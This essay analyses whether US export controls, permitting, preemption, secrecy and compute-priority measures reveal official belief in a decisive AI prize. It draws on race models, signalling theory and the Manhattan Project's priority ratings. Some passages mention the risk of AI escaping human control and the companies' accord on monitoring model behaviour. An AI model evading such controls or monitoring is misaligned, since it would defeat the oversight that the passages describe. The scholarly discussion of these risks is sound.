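# What export controls, permits, preemption, secrecy and compute priority reveal about state belief in a decisive AI prize

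## What it means for a state to believe in a decisive AI prize

A decisive AI prize is an advantage from leading in artificial intelligence (AI) so large that the winner could gain lasting dominance over its rivals. Researchers disagree about whether such a prize exists, but US officials often speak as though it does. Since 2024 they have described AI as a race, promised American dominance, and more than once invoked the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

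*Prize belief* is a government's own estimate, whatever it says in public, that a decisive AI prize exists and that states can win or lose it. This belief comes in degrees, and an official who gives the prize one chance in ten may still have good reason to act on it because the stakes would be so high. Speeches are weak evidence of prize belief, since politicians have many reasons to praise a fashionable industry. The belief should also affect what a government does, most obviously its budget but also its use of *non-budgetary levers*, which are measures that work through rules, permissions, secrecy or priority and need little public spending.

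The case for a decisive prize rests largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how this could happen. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks, including AI engineering, at least as well as the most competent humans. It could then design better AI, which would design better AI still, until the process reached superintelligence, far beyond any human mind. The paper cites an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that rate, a one-year lead would be worth ten years of progress at the old pace, so a small head start could become a very large one.

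### The prize in models of a race

Economists and philosophers have put this idea into formal models, most of which share a structure. Each competitor gains by arriving first, but moving faster costs money and increases danger, so it speeds up until the gain from more speed no longer outweighs both. A competitor that believes the prize is bigger will therefore move faster. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a model of this kind to show how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

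In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a race between AI companies for commercial leadership. Each company decides what share of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to spend on making its models more capable. A larger share gets the company sooner to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, because safety research has had less time to accumulate. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out every company's stake. If none occurs, every company keeps a business of some value, and one also wins the prize. A company's odds of winning improve the earlier it reaches this level of AI.

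In Gan's baseline, three racing companies put half their compute into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and run a 6 percent risk. Gan attributes most of the haste to the prize. A racing company will accept another month's delay only if it cuts the accumulated danger by at least 0.083, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the racing company's 0.083.

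These figures illustrate the mechanism but are not measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted how strongly the prize motivates the companies until they chose to race at that speed. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size. If arriving early is half as decisive for winning the prize, the race takes about 29 months and the risk falls to 49 percent. If it is twice as decisive, the companies put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows, and the risk rises to 81 percent.

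The same model shows why the definition of prize belief needs the words "win or lose". If the prize were awarded by lottery, regardless of when each company arrived, Gan's companies would spend a third of one percent of their compute on research, however valuable the prize. A government would likewise have little reason to hurry if it thought its country was certain to keep its lead or had already lost the race.

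A government may also race because it thinks delay is useless. When Gan assumes that safety research makes no progress over time, waiting only prolongs the danger, and even companies under a common rule do not slow down. A government may also believe firmly in the prize and still go slowly because it fears catastrophe more. A state's other beliefs seldom stay the same, but when they do, belief in the prize makes it race faster.

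### Growth, military edge and lasting dominance

Official language makes it hard to identify belief in a decisive AI prize because it conflates three claims about AI. For example, the order on state AI laws that President Donald Trump signed in December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the claim that American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains."

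Someone could endorse that sentence while believing only that AI matters for economic growth. They would want AI built and used widely, but wouldn't see coming second as a disaster, since countries that electrified late still got electricity. Someone else could endorse it because AI gives a military edge. On that view, a lead matters a good deal while it lasts, and rivals will work to copy, steal or counter the technology. Prize belief is the much stronger view that the first to arrive gains lasting dominance, so whoever comes second never catches up.

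Gan's model can express the difference if we treat its companies as countries. It divides the value at stake into a part that every competitor keeps and a part that only the winner gets, and Gan sets the winner's part at 50%. Someone who expects AI to bring only growth would set it near 0%, and someone who expects lasting dominance would set it near 100%. Someone who expects a military edge would choose a figure in between, depending on how long the edge would last.

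Scholars mostly disagree about whether a military edge would lead to lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues report fears that superintelligence could find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would cancel the adversary's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, and some point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Rendall and colleagues also worry that if the AI escapes human control, no country will win the prize. A careful official could accept the claims about AI's military value and still agree with Fearon that countermeasures could prevent it from cancelling a nuclear deterrent.

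The word "dominance" is also ambiguous. It can mean dominance *in* AI, where American firms sell the best models and chips, which is an ordinary industrial aim, or dominance *through* AI, which is power over rival states. The promise to enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance" in a June 2026 order in the Federal Register (2026) fits either meaning, as does Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

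### What officials have said, and whom it bound

The plainest statement of belief in a decisive AI prize from an official American body came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, on which the United States held a monopoly for a few years. The recommendation was not binding on Congress.

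In July 2025 Trump released an AI Action Plan. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the plan called for examining and removing regulations that hinder American leadership. Such a plan has no legal force until agencies act on it or the president turns parts of it into orders. A government that only wanted an industry to grow would also remove burdensome regulation.

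In November 2025, Trump revived the Manhattan Project comparison in an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He declared that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" and called the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the bomb programme. The work is much milder than the commission's proposal. The Genesis Mission is to build a platform that uses the government's scientific datasets to train scientific models and to create AI agents that test hypotheses. The order directs federal agencies, and the Department of Energy has since announced awards under it, but a government could want faster science without expecting to dominate anyone.

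The rhetoric peaked on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order applies the new name to whatever the existing statute already counts as AI. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. The order is therefore weaker evidence of belief in a decisive prize than an announcement that the decisive technology had arrived would be.

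Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy lawyers, explains that the order requires little. Agencies must change their wording in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Existing regulations, contracts and the legal definition of AI stay the same. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose legislation on the new term. Giella compares the order with Trump's renaming of the Gulf of Mexico and of the Department of Defense, and the comparison seems apt. Changing a name takes almost no money or effort, so a president with no view about lasting dominance could easily have done it.

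On the same day Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that developers of the most advanced models should have four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
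- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is fair because it creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports different reactions from its supporters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

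Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and expects it to leave the race as fast as before. The model suggests that companies would give up part of any gain in safety by going faster. When Gan makes every company devote a quarter of its compute to safety, up from a twentieth, the risk falls from 75 to about 54 percent, and the companies raise their research from half their compute to three quarters. An accord of this kind suits both a government that wants to win a race and one that simply dislikes regulation.

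Five days later, Trump wrote that a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, would coordinate the government's effort to keep America in the lead in a technology that "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution" (quoted in ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The vice president and the treasury secretary are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

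Trump did not say what powers the Force would have (*Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, The News International, 2026). Clayton came closer than most to stating a belief in a decisive prize, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". But Clayton's reason was the danger from adversaries, and someone who expected only a temporary military advantage would give that reason just as readily. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the Force had given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The accord had called for such auditors without a deadline.

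### Whose belief it is

A state is made up of many people who disagree, so speaking of what "Washington" believes can mislead. Even the renaming order, which required little, met resistance. Giella found "AI" and "Super Intelligence" side by side on a State Department page, and "AI" in the names of six of 12 Energy Department projects announced under the new label. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use the new one only for a model at or near real superintelligence.

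Congress also differs from the president on substance. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders later declared AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced development. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. These proposals are consistent with a belief that AI is important, since someone who wants to ban superintelligence may rate its power as highly as Clayton does but doubt that any country could control it.

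The president can sign orders, and the departments under the president can write and enforce rules, but Congress approves the money. A bold speech and a modest appropriation may therefore come from different people with different estimates of the prize. If a measure reveals a belief, it is primarily the belief of whoever had the power to take that measure.

### Small budgets and five levers

The federal government spends much less on AI than AI companies do, and far less than a government would presumably pay for lasting dominance over its rivals. Either officials do not believe what they say about AI, or their belief shows in measures that cost the Treasury little.

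Five non-budgetary levers are the likeliest places to find it:

- Export controls forbid or license the supply of goods, software or technology, such as AI chips, to foreign users.
- Secrecy rules keep research, models or other information away from rivals by limiting who may see it.
- Faster energy and permitting means quicker official approval for data centres and for the power plants and lines that feed them.
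- Preemption is federal law or action that overrides the laws of US states.
- Priority claims on compute put government-backed work first in the queue for chips, data centres and electricity, for instance through a priority rating, a legal order that makes a supplier fill a government-backed order before others.

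## How a policy choice can show what a government believes

A government could use any of these five policies without expecting a decisive prize. Officials may speed up permits because voters want cheaper electricity, or restrict exports because they distrust the buyer. Inferring a belief from a policy therefore requires a theory of how actions reveal information. Economists and political scientists have developed two, one for acts intended as messages and one for choices that can reveal information even if nobody meant them to.

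### Signals and revealed preferences

A *signal* is an act meant to change what an audience thinks. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from a choice that someone made for its own results. A single measure can both send a signal and reveal a preference. If Washington restricted chip sales to China to show Beijing how seriously it took AI, the restriction would be a signal. If Washington restricted the sales only to slow Chinese AI, and would have done so secretly had that been possible, the restriction would not be a signal, but it would still show what officials were willing to give up.

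Scholars often use the word "signal" more loosely. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), a founding paper of signaling theory, applies it to any visible attribute that a person can change, and adds that someone acquiring an education "need not think of himself as signaling". *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) goes further and treats every visible action of an AI company as a possible signal, whatever the company intended.

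Policies chosen for their results are better evidence of what a government believes than policies chosen to send a message, because the sender may have a reason to mislead. Officials who want to impress a rival, alarm Congress or please an industry will choose measures that suggest they believe in a decisive AI prize, whether or not they do. Others may want to hide the belief. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, and warn that a foreign government might attack first if it feared an overwhelming American lead. An administration that believed in the prize and shared that worry would have reason to play down its belief. So a quiet choice made for its results can be better evidence than a public one, although it is harder to find.

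In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis made a related distinction. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, he contrasted signals, which an actor can send easily, with indices, which are hard to fake because they require too much sacrifice or are too much a part of the actor's make-up. Spence borrowed both words but used "index" for an attribute that nobody can choose, such as age. Governments can change almost any policy, so Jervis's sense is more useful here. The relevant policies are those that a government would have to sacrifice too much to imitate if it did not believe in a decisive prize.

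### What makes a signal believable

Spence asked how an employer could learn anything from a diploma. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones only 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anybody with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. After paying for 1.5 units, a less productive worker would be left with 0.5 and a more productive worker with 1.25, compared with the 1 that either could earn without schooling. So only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive turns out to be right.

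Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work, because everybody would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one. Spence's critical assumption is that getting the diploma is less of a burden for the productive workers. If the burden were the same for everyone, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however heavy the burden was.

A government that believes in a decisive AI prize expects a larger return from an export ban or a secrecy rule, though the policy's drawbacks stay the same. It may therefore accept drawbacks that would seem absurd to anyone without that belief. Accepting large drawbacks is evidence of the belief only if a government without it would refuse to do so.

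Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied this logic to states and distinguished two ways for leaders to make a threat or commitment costly. They can *sink costs* by taking on the cost at once, as when they mobilise troops. They can also *tie their hands* by ensuring that backing down later would hurt them, usually through a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method because they use it only when ready to follow through. Fearon noted that this result does not hold in some real cases, which he considered a puzzle.

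In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) argues that mobilising troops sinks costs, since the state must pay for it whatever happens, but also ties the state's hands by raising its chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible when a model includes both effects. The AI levers resemble mobilisation because they impose costs and also change who is likely to lead, so observers can't treat them purely as signals.

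Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argued that Fearon's two mechanisms belong to a set of four. Quek classified costs by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does next. Sunk costs come first and cannot be recovered, while the costs of tied hands come later and only if the sender backs down. *Instalment costs* come later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. *Reducible costs* come first, but the sender can offset them by following through. For example, a state that builds bomb shelters in a crisis lowers the cost of fighting the war it threatens.

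*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applies the four mechanisms to AI.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At the outset | No | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
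| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only by backing down | Public commitments to test models; votes in international bodies |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the outset | Yes, following through offsets the cost | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

Most of these examples would help a government or company reassure others that it will handle AI responsibly. CSET's three case studies concern military AI, the promotion of "democratic AI" that respects civil liberties, and companies' release of language models. None is about showing belief in a decisive prize, but the classification can still be used for that. Licensing rules, one of its entries, are harder to interpret. A sunk cost is evidence about the beliefs of whoever pays it, and AI developers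 pay most of the cost of a licensing rule. Even a very expensive rule may cost the government little, and so be weak evidence of what the government believes.

Small costs may also add little to a signal's credibility. In December 2017 Quek had 1,707 American adults read about a Country X that threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. The signal cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly", and participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. With tied hands and instalments, too, a cost of 2 earned no higher a rating than a cost of 0. The rating rose at each step only with reducible costs, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

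Quek's participants were members of the public judging an imaginary threat, so their ratings show how audiences react to signals but can't show which signals are truthful. The ratings do fit Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. If a government says it is racing for lasting dominance but accepts only a trivial inconvenience, that may not be even weak evidence that it believes what it says.

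Patell and Guest use Quek's mechanisms to ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival once it had dominant AI. They find two obstacles, which also affect what a policy can show about a government's beliefs. The first, the power shift problem, is that the gains from dominance could far exceed any sacrifice a government makes today, so an aggressive government could make the sacrifice, wait and then break its promise. By the same reasoning, the larger officials believe the prize is, the less an ordinary political sacrifice should matter to them. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge change, and so do their aims. A policy that one administration adopted is therefore poor evidence of what the next one believes, unless the next one makes sacrifices to keep it.

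An administration that relies on revocable orders may believe in a decisive AI prize as firmly as one that writes its policy into a treaty. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War crises that states avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. If Reiter is right, governments prefer commitments they can escape even when the stakes are very high.

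### How much belief a cost can show

The signalling literature explains why costs matter, but working out how much belief a given cost implies takes a little algebra. Suppose officials think that a decisive prize exists with probability *p*, and that winning it would be worth *V* to them. They think a certain policy would raise their chance of winning, if the prize exists, by *D*. The policy also brings ordinary benefits *B*, such as jobs or grateful voters, whether or not the prize exists. It costs the officials *C*, which includes political trouble as well as money. *V*, *B* and *C* are in dollars, so political trouble counts as whatever the officials would pay to avoid it.

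If their chance of winning without the lever is *q*, the prize is worth *pqV* to them in expectation. With the lever, their position is worth *p*(*q* + *D*)*V* + *B* − *C*. Subtracting one from the other removes *q*, and officials who weigh expected gains against costs will adopt the lever if

*pDV* + *B* > *C*, which is the same as *pV* > (*C* − *B*) / *D*.

Suppose a lever costs the officials who choose it $10 billion, brings them $4 billion in ordinary benefits, and in their view raises the chance of winning by two percentage points, so *D* is 0.02. The ordinary benefits leave $6 billion of the cost unexplained. Dividing $6 billion by 0.02 gives $300 billion, so officials who adopt the lever must value the prize at more than that, after allowing for the chance that it doesn't exist.

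If a measure's ordinary benefits are at least as large as its cost, even officials who saw no chance of a prize would adopt it, so its adoption shows nothing about whether the government believes in one. This is usually true of measures that industry, voters and the agency in charge all want for their own reasons, however urgently a president talks about them.

The threshold is very sensitive to *D*. It would fall to $30 billion if officials expected the same measure to raise their odds by 20 points, and rise to $3 trillion if they expected 0.2 points. The relevant effect is the one officials expected when they chose, even if they were badly wrong. An official who is confident that a measure will work therefore reveals less by adopting it than a sceptic does.

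Refusals need to be interpreted just as carefully. Officials who turn down the lever in the example either value the prize at less than $300 billion or doubt that the lever would help. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes a similar problem in research on education. If students ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree will earn them, a researcher who assumes otherwise may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. Likewise, an observer who assumes that federal money would speed up American AI could mistake a small AI budget for indifference to the prize, when officials may think that companies will spend enough without government money.

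The threshold also doesn't separate *p* from *V*. A *pV* of $300 billion could be a 1 percent chance of a prize worth $30 trillion, about a year of American economic output, or a 30 percent chance of $1 trillion. It could even be a certain $300 billion, which would be a valuable market but far short of lasting dominance. Observing more policy choices can narrow the range for *pV* but can't separate its two parts, because *p* and *V* enter every one of these inequalities as a product.

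Economists have met this problem in simpler settings. Manski discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which many researchers have taken as a sign that people like fairness. Manski considers six kinds of proposer, each either selfish or fair-minded, with one of three expectations about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer half, but two of those four are selfish and do so only because they expect the other player to reject low offers.

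Beck (2024) makes the same point against an economic theory in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. The theory goes back to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to study choices without appealing to anything unobservable in people's minds. Beck objects that choices can't identify preferences unless the observer also knows the chooser's beliefs. In an example Beck borrows from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. An observer who didn't know this would wrongly infer that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, and would predict Sam's later choices badly.

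With governments and AI, the observer instead wants to infer the belief, and so has to assume something about preferences, such as how much officials value dominance over China or fear losing an election. Manski recommends asking people directly for their probabilities. The closest equivalent for a government would be an internal forecast that put a number on the chance of a decisive prize. Without one, observers can use a government's choice of a policy with serious drawbacks to draw a conclusion about *pV*, the chance of the prize multiplied by its value to officials, but only a looser one about *p*, the chance itself.

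### How far a lever should move an estimate

Nobody knows *B*, *C* and *D* precisely enough to treat a threshold as proof. It is more realistic to ask how likely a government would be to adopt the lever if it held the belief, and how likely if it did not. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1 means that the lever is no evidence, and the further the ratio rises above 1, the more the lever should raise an observer's estimate that the government holds the belief.

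The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 of 100 governments believe in a decisive AI prize, so an observer who knows nothing else about one of them should give it a 20 percent chance of being a believer. Now suppose 90 percent of believers and 70 percent of the rest adopt a policy that has few downsides for them. The adopters are then 18 believers and 56 others, so about 24 percent of them are believers. Seeing a government adopt the policy therefore raises the estimate only from 20 to 24 percent.

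Suppose 20 of 100 governments believe in a decisive AI prize, and 30 percent of believers and 5 percent of the others adopt a policy with serious drawbacks. Six believers and four others then adopt it, so seeing a government adopt it raises the estimated chance that it is a believer from 20 to 60 percent. Of the 90 governments that don't adopt it, 14 are believers, so the estimate for each of those 90 falls to about 16 percent.

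| Invented example | Likelihood ratio if adopted | Estimate if adopted | Estimate if not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap lever | 1.3 | 24% | 8% |
| Costly lever | 6 | 60% | 16% |

In the table, adopting the cheap lever is weak evidence of belief, but failing to adopt it cuts the estimate from 20 to 8 percent, a bigger fall than failing to adopt the costly one. A government that won't take even a free and popular step towards winning is unlikely to think it is in a race for dominance. A government may decline an expensive step for many reasons, and in the example most believers decline it too.

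These calculations go wrong if an observer counts connected levers as separate evidence. Suppose a government adopts five levers that require little sacrifice, each with the ratio of 1.3 above. If the five decisions were independent, together they would raise the estimate from 20 to about 47 percent. If the same advisers chose all five for the same reasons as part of a single plan, they amount to one decision, and the estimate should stay at 24 percent. The error is larger with levers that require more sacrifice. Two independent ones would raise the estimate to 90 percent, while two that always come as a pair would leave it at 60 percent.

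Most real cases lie between these extremes. How much evidence a new policy adds then depends on how probable it was, given the policies already in place, for a government that believes in a decisive AI prize and for one that doesn't. An administration that has preempted state rules to please technology companies will probably speed up their building permits for the same reason, so the permits add little evidence of belief. A later policy that the companies hated would add a good deal more.

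The invented percentages hide the hardest part, which is estimating how often governments that don't believe in a decisive AI prize adopt such measures. The best guide is how governments have treated technologies that nobody thought would decide the balance of power. If they have routinely treated those technologies the same way, the percentage for non-believers is high, and adopting the measure for AI is weak evidence that a government believes in such a prize.

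### Four questions for any lever

The algebra and the invented example come down to four questions that an observer can put to any particular lever without pretending to know the numbers:

1. Who bears the cost?
2. Who would do it without prize belief?
3. Did it last when the costs rose?
4. What further step would a believer take?

*Who bears the cost* matters because *C* is the cost to the chooser. When a government restricts chip exports, the chipmaker loses the sales. The official who signs the rule is affected only through lobbying, angry donors, lower tax receipts or retaliation from abroad. The total damage to the economy may be huge while the part that reaches the official is small, and only that part is evidence of the official's belief. Timing matters for the same reason. If the costs will come after the next election, a politician may treat them as somebody else's, and Quek's instalment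 costs lose some of their force for this reason.

To find out who would support a measure without believing in a decisive AI prize, an analyst can list the people with other motives. Companies may want the measure for profit, agencies for the authority it gives them, and legislators for a factory in their district. Security officials may want it because they oppose a rival on every front. It is best to write this list before looking at how the government justified the measure, because people who study foreign governments are prone to the errors that Jervis found in decision-makers. In Snyder's summary, decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see, and they overestimate how far an opponent intends the harm its actions cause. An analyst in Beijing who expects Washington to seek domination will find evidence of it in almost any American rule, and an American analyst who expects the same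 of Beijing will make the same mistake.

Whether a government keeps a lever often reveals more than whether it adopted one, because it can try a reversible measure while the cost is low. Suppose the lever from the earlier example costs its choosers only $3 billion at first, against the same $4 billion of ordinary benefits. Adopting it then shows nothing about their belief in a prize. If the cost later climbs to $10 billion and they keep the lever, they have accepted the $300 billion threshold. If they drop it, they have probably rejected that threshold. But a measure can also last because repeal takes effort and because the staff and firms that have come to depend on it defend it. Survival is therefore the strongest evidence when someone with the power to end the measure considered doing so under real pressure and declined.

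Asking about a further step guards against reading too much into one dramatic act. Officials who value the prize at more than $300 billion should also adopt any other lever with a lower threshold. A lever that costs $5 billion, brings $3 billion of ordinary benefits and raises the odds by the same two points has a threshold of $100 billion. If the officials adopt the first lever and refuse this one, their choices contradict each other, unless the first has already achieved what the second would. Samuelson's theory relies on such tests because only consistent choices can reveal a preference. With governments, an inconsistency usually means that the observer has misjudged a cost or a benefit, or that different people made the two choices. It may also mean that ordinary benefits mattered more to the first choice than anyone admitted.

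A government that believes in a decisive AI prize but also fears catastrophe might refuse a policy that speeds up research. The further step used to test for this belief therefore has to be one that even a cautious believer would want, such as protecting the most advanced models from theft.

### When the measure creates the threat

Securitization theory challenges the assumption, made so far in this section, that officials first hold a belief and then act on it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which treats security as something people bring about by speaking and acting in a certain way. A leader presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something an audience values, such as the nation. If the audience accepts this, it will also accept emergency measures that it would reject in ordinary politics. The theory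 explains how such a claim succeeds, whether or not the threat is real.

Applied to AI, the theory suggests that secrecy orders and emergency powers may help persuade people that the country's survival is at stake, because they see the government acting as though it were. Other governments see this too. Jervis's work on the security dilemma, as Snyder describes it, concerns situations in which any step one state takes for its own safety makes other states less safe. If a rival responds to American controls by speeding up its own programme, the response will look like proof that there was already a race. An observer who then cites the controls as evidence of belief in a decisive prize has the causation backwards, since the controls helped to produce that belief.

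This is a serious objection to using public emergency measures as evidence, and part of the answer is to accept it. An official who wants emergency powers for their own sake, or wants a frightened public, gains something from the measure whether or not there is a prize. That gain belongs in *B*, and once it is included, many dramatic measures fall below the threshold and provide no evidence of belief in a prize, as a securitization theorist would say.

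Secret sacrifices are better evidence of belief than public ones, because officials who only want an audience to feel threatened have little reason to make sacrifices it will never see. If they put scarce money and staff into a classified programme, or privately overrule a friendly industry and take no credit for it, belief in the threat explains their choice better than persuasion does. The test is imperfect because secret measures have audiences of their own, including rival agencies and the congressional committees that approve the money.

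Officials may also persuade themselves. A minister who has spent two years describing AI as a race for survival may come to believe it and accept real sacrifices for it. Those sacrifices are good evidence that the minister believes it now, but not that the minister believed it when the first measures were adopted. That requires evidence from the time, and the most useful would be a choice that required real sacrifice, made before officials began publicly describing AI as a race.

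## The same powers in the atomic bomb programme and for ordinary technologies

American history provides some evidence of how a government uses measures like the five AI levers, both when it sees a decisive prize and when it does not. Between 1942 and 1946 the United States built a weapon that its leaders thought could decide a war, and it used many non-budgetary levers in the process. It has since used similar powers for software, gas terminals and telephone companies, which nobody expected to decide the balance of power.

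Trump's Genesis Mission order invites comparison with the atomic bomb programme. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has also made the comparison, calling for a "Manhattan Project 2" to secure American predominance in AI, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*.

### What officials believed and what they spent

The scientists who first urged a bomb programme feared that Germany might already have one. In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt approved a report that put the force of a bomb at many thousands of tons of TNT and recommended the highest priority for the most promising plants. The vice president, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff had already approved it, according to the official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the project.

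By the spring of 1945, General Groves, the head of the atomic bomb project, was claiming something closer to both victory in the war and the larger prize of lasting dominance. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), he wrote that the bomb "should be a decisive factor in winning the present war" and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons.

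The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion through 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. In its peak year the project took about 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP. The same share of GDP today would be about $120 billion a year.

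Other projects cost as much without promising a decisive weapon. Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the B-29 bomber at about $3 billion. The Apollo moon programme also peaked at 0.4 percent of the economy, and at 2.2 percent of federal spending. A budget of this size shows that a government cares a great deal about a project, but not that it expects to dominate its rivals.

The money was also hard to see. The Congressional Research Service reports that in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department almost unrestricted funding for a project they knew almost nothing about. Anyone relying on the public budget of 1943 would have misjudged how strongly the American government believed in the bomb.

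### Priority, silver and land

During the war, factories had more orders than they could fill, so the War Production Board ranked orders by urgency and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. In July 1942 the bomb project got a rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction. Its rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944, but only when the ratings of other construction projects rose too. The Manhattan District explains that officials kept the general rating ordinary to avoid attracting attention.

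The bomb programme's exceptional power was a less visible one, the authority to give AAA, the highest priority rating, to anything it could not otherwise get in time. Groves and his district engineer obtained this authority on 26 September 1942. The board normally wanted a detailed justification for each AAA rating, which secrecy ruled out, so a project officer in Washington issued the ratings and reported each one within 24 hours. The District's history describes this delegation as "the only one of its kind". James Conant, the chemist who advised the project, later called the AAA rating one of its turning points, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*.

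Early in 1943 the project urgently needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but about 80 percent of the company's orders already had priority ratings of about AA-1, far above the project's AA-3. Only an AAA rating could get the equipment delivered on time.

Groves's staff could use the AAA priority rating more freely than almost anyone else. From October 1944 to February 1945, the project accounted for 41 percent of all AAA orders by value, against 23 percent for the rest of the Army. Even so, its AAA certificates totaled only a little over $77 million by March 1946, about 4 percent of the project's cost.

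The War Production Board also issued directives that overrode every rating. About 1,200 went to steel mills and foundries for the project's sole benefit. The project reserved about 95 percent of the alloy steel machining capacity at the Duriron Company in Ohio. In September 1944 the board ordered the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal electricity supplier in the Northwest, to serve the Hanford plutonium works before any other customer in an emergency, regardless of its contracts, but no such emergency occurred.

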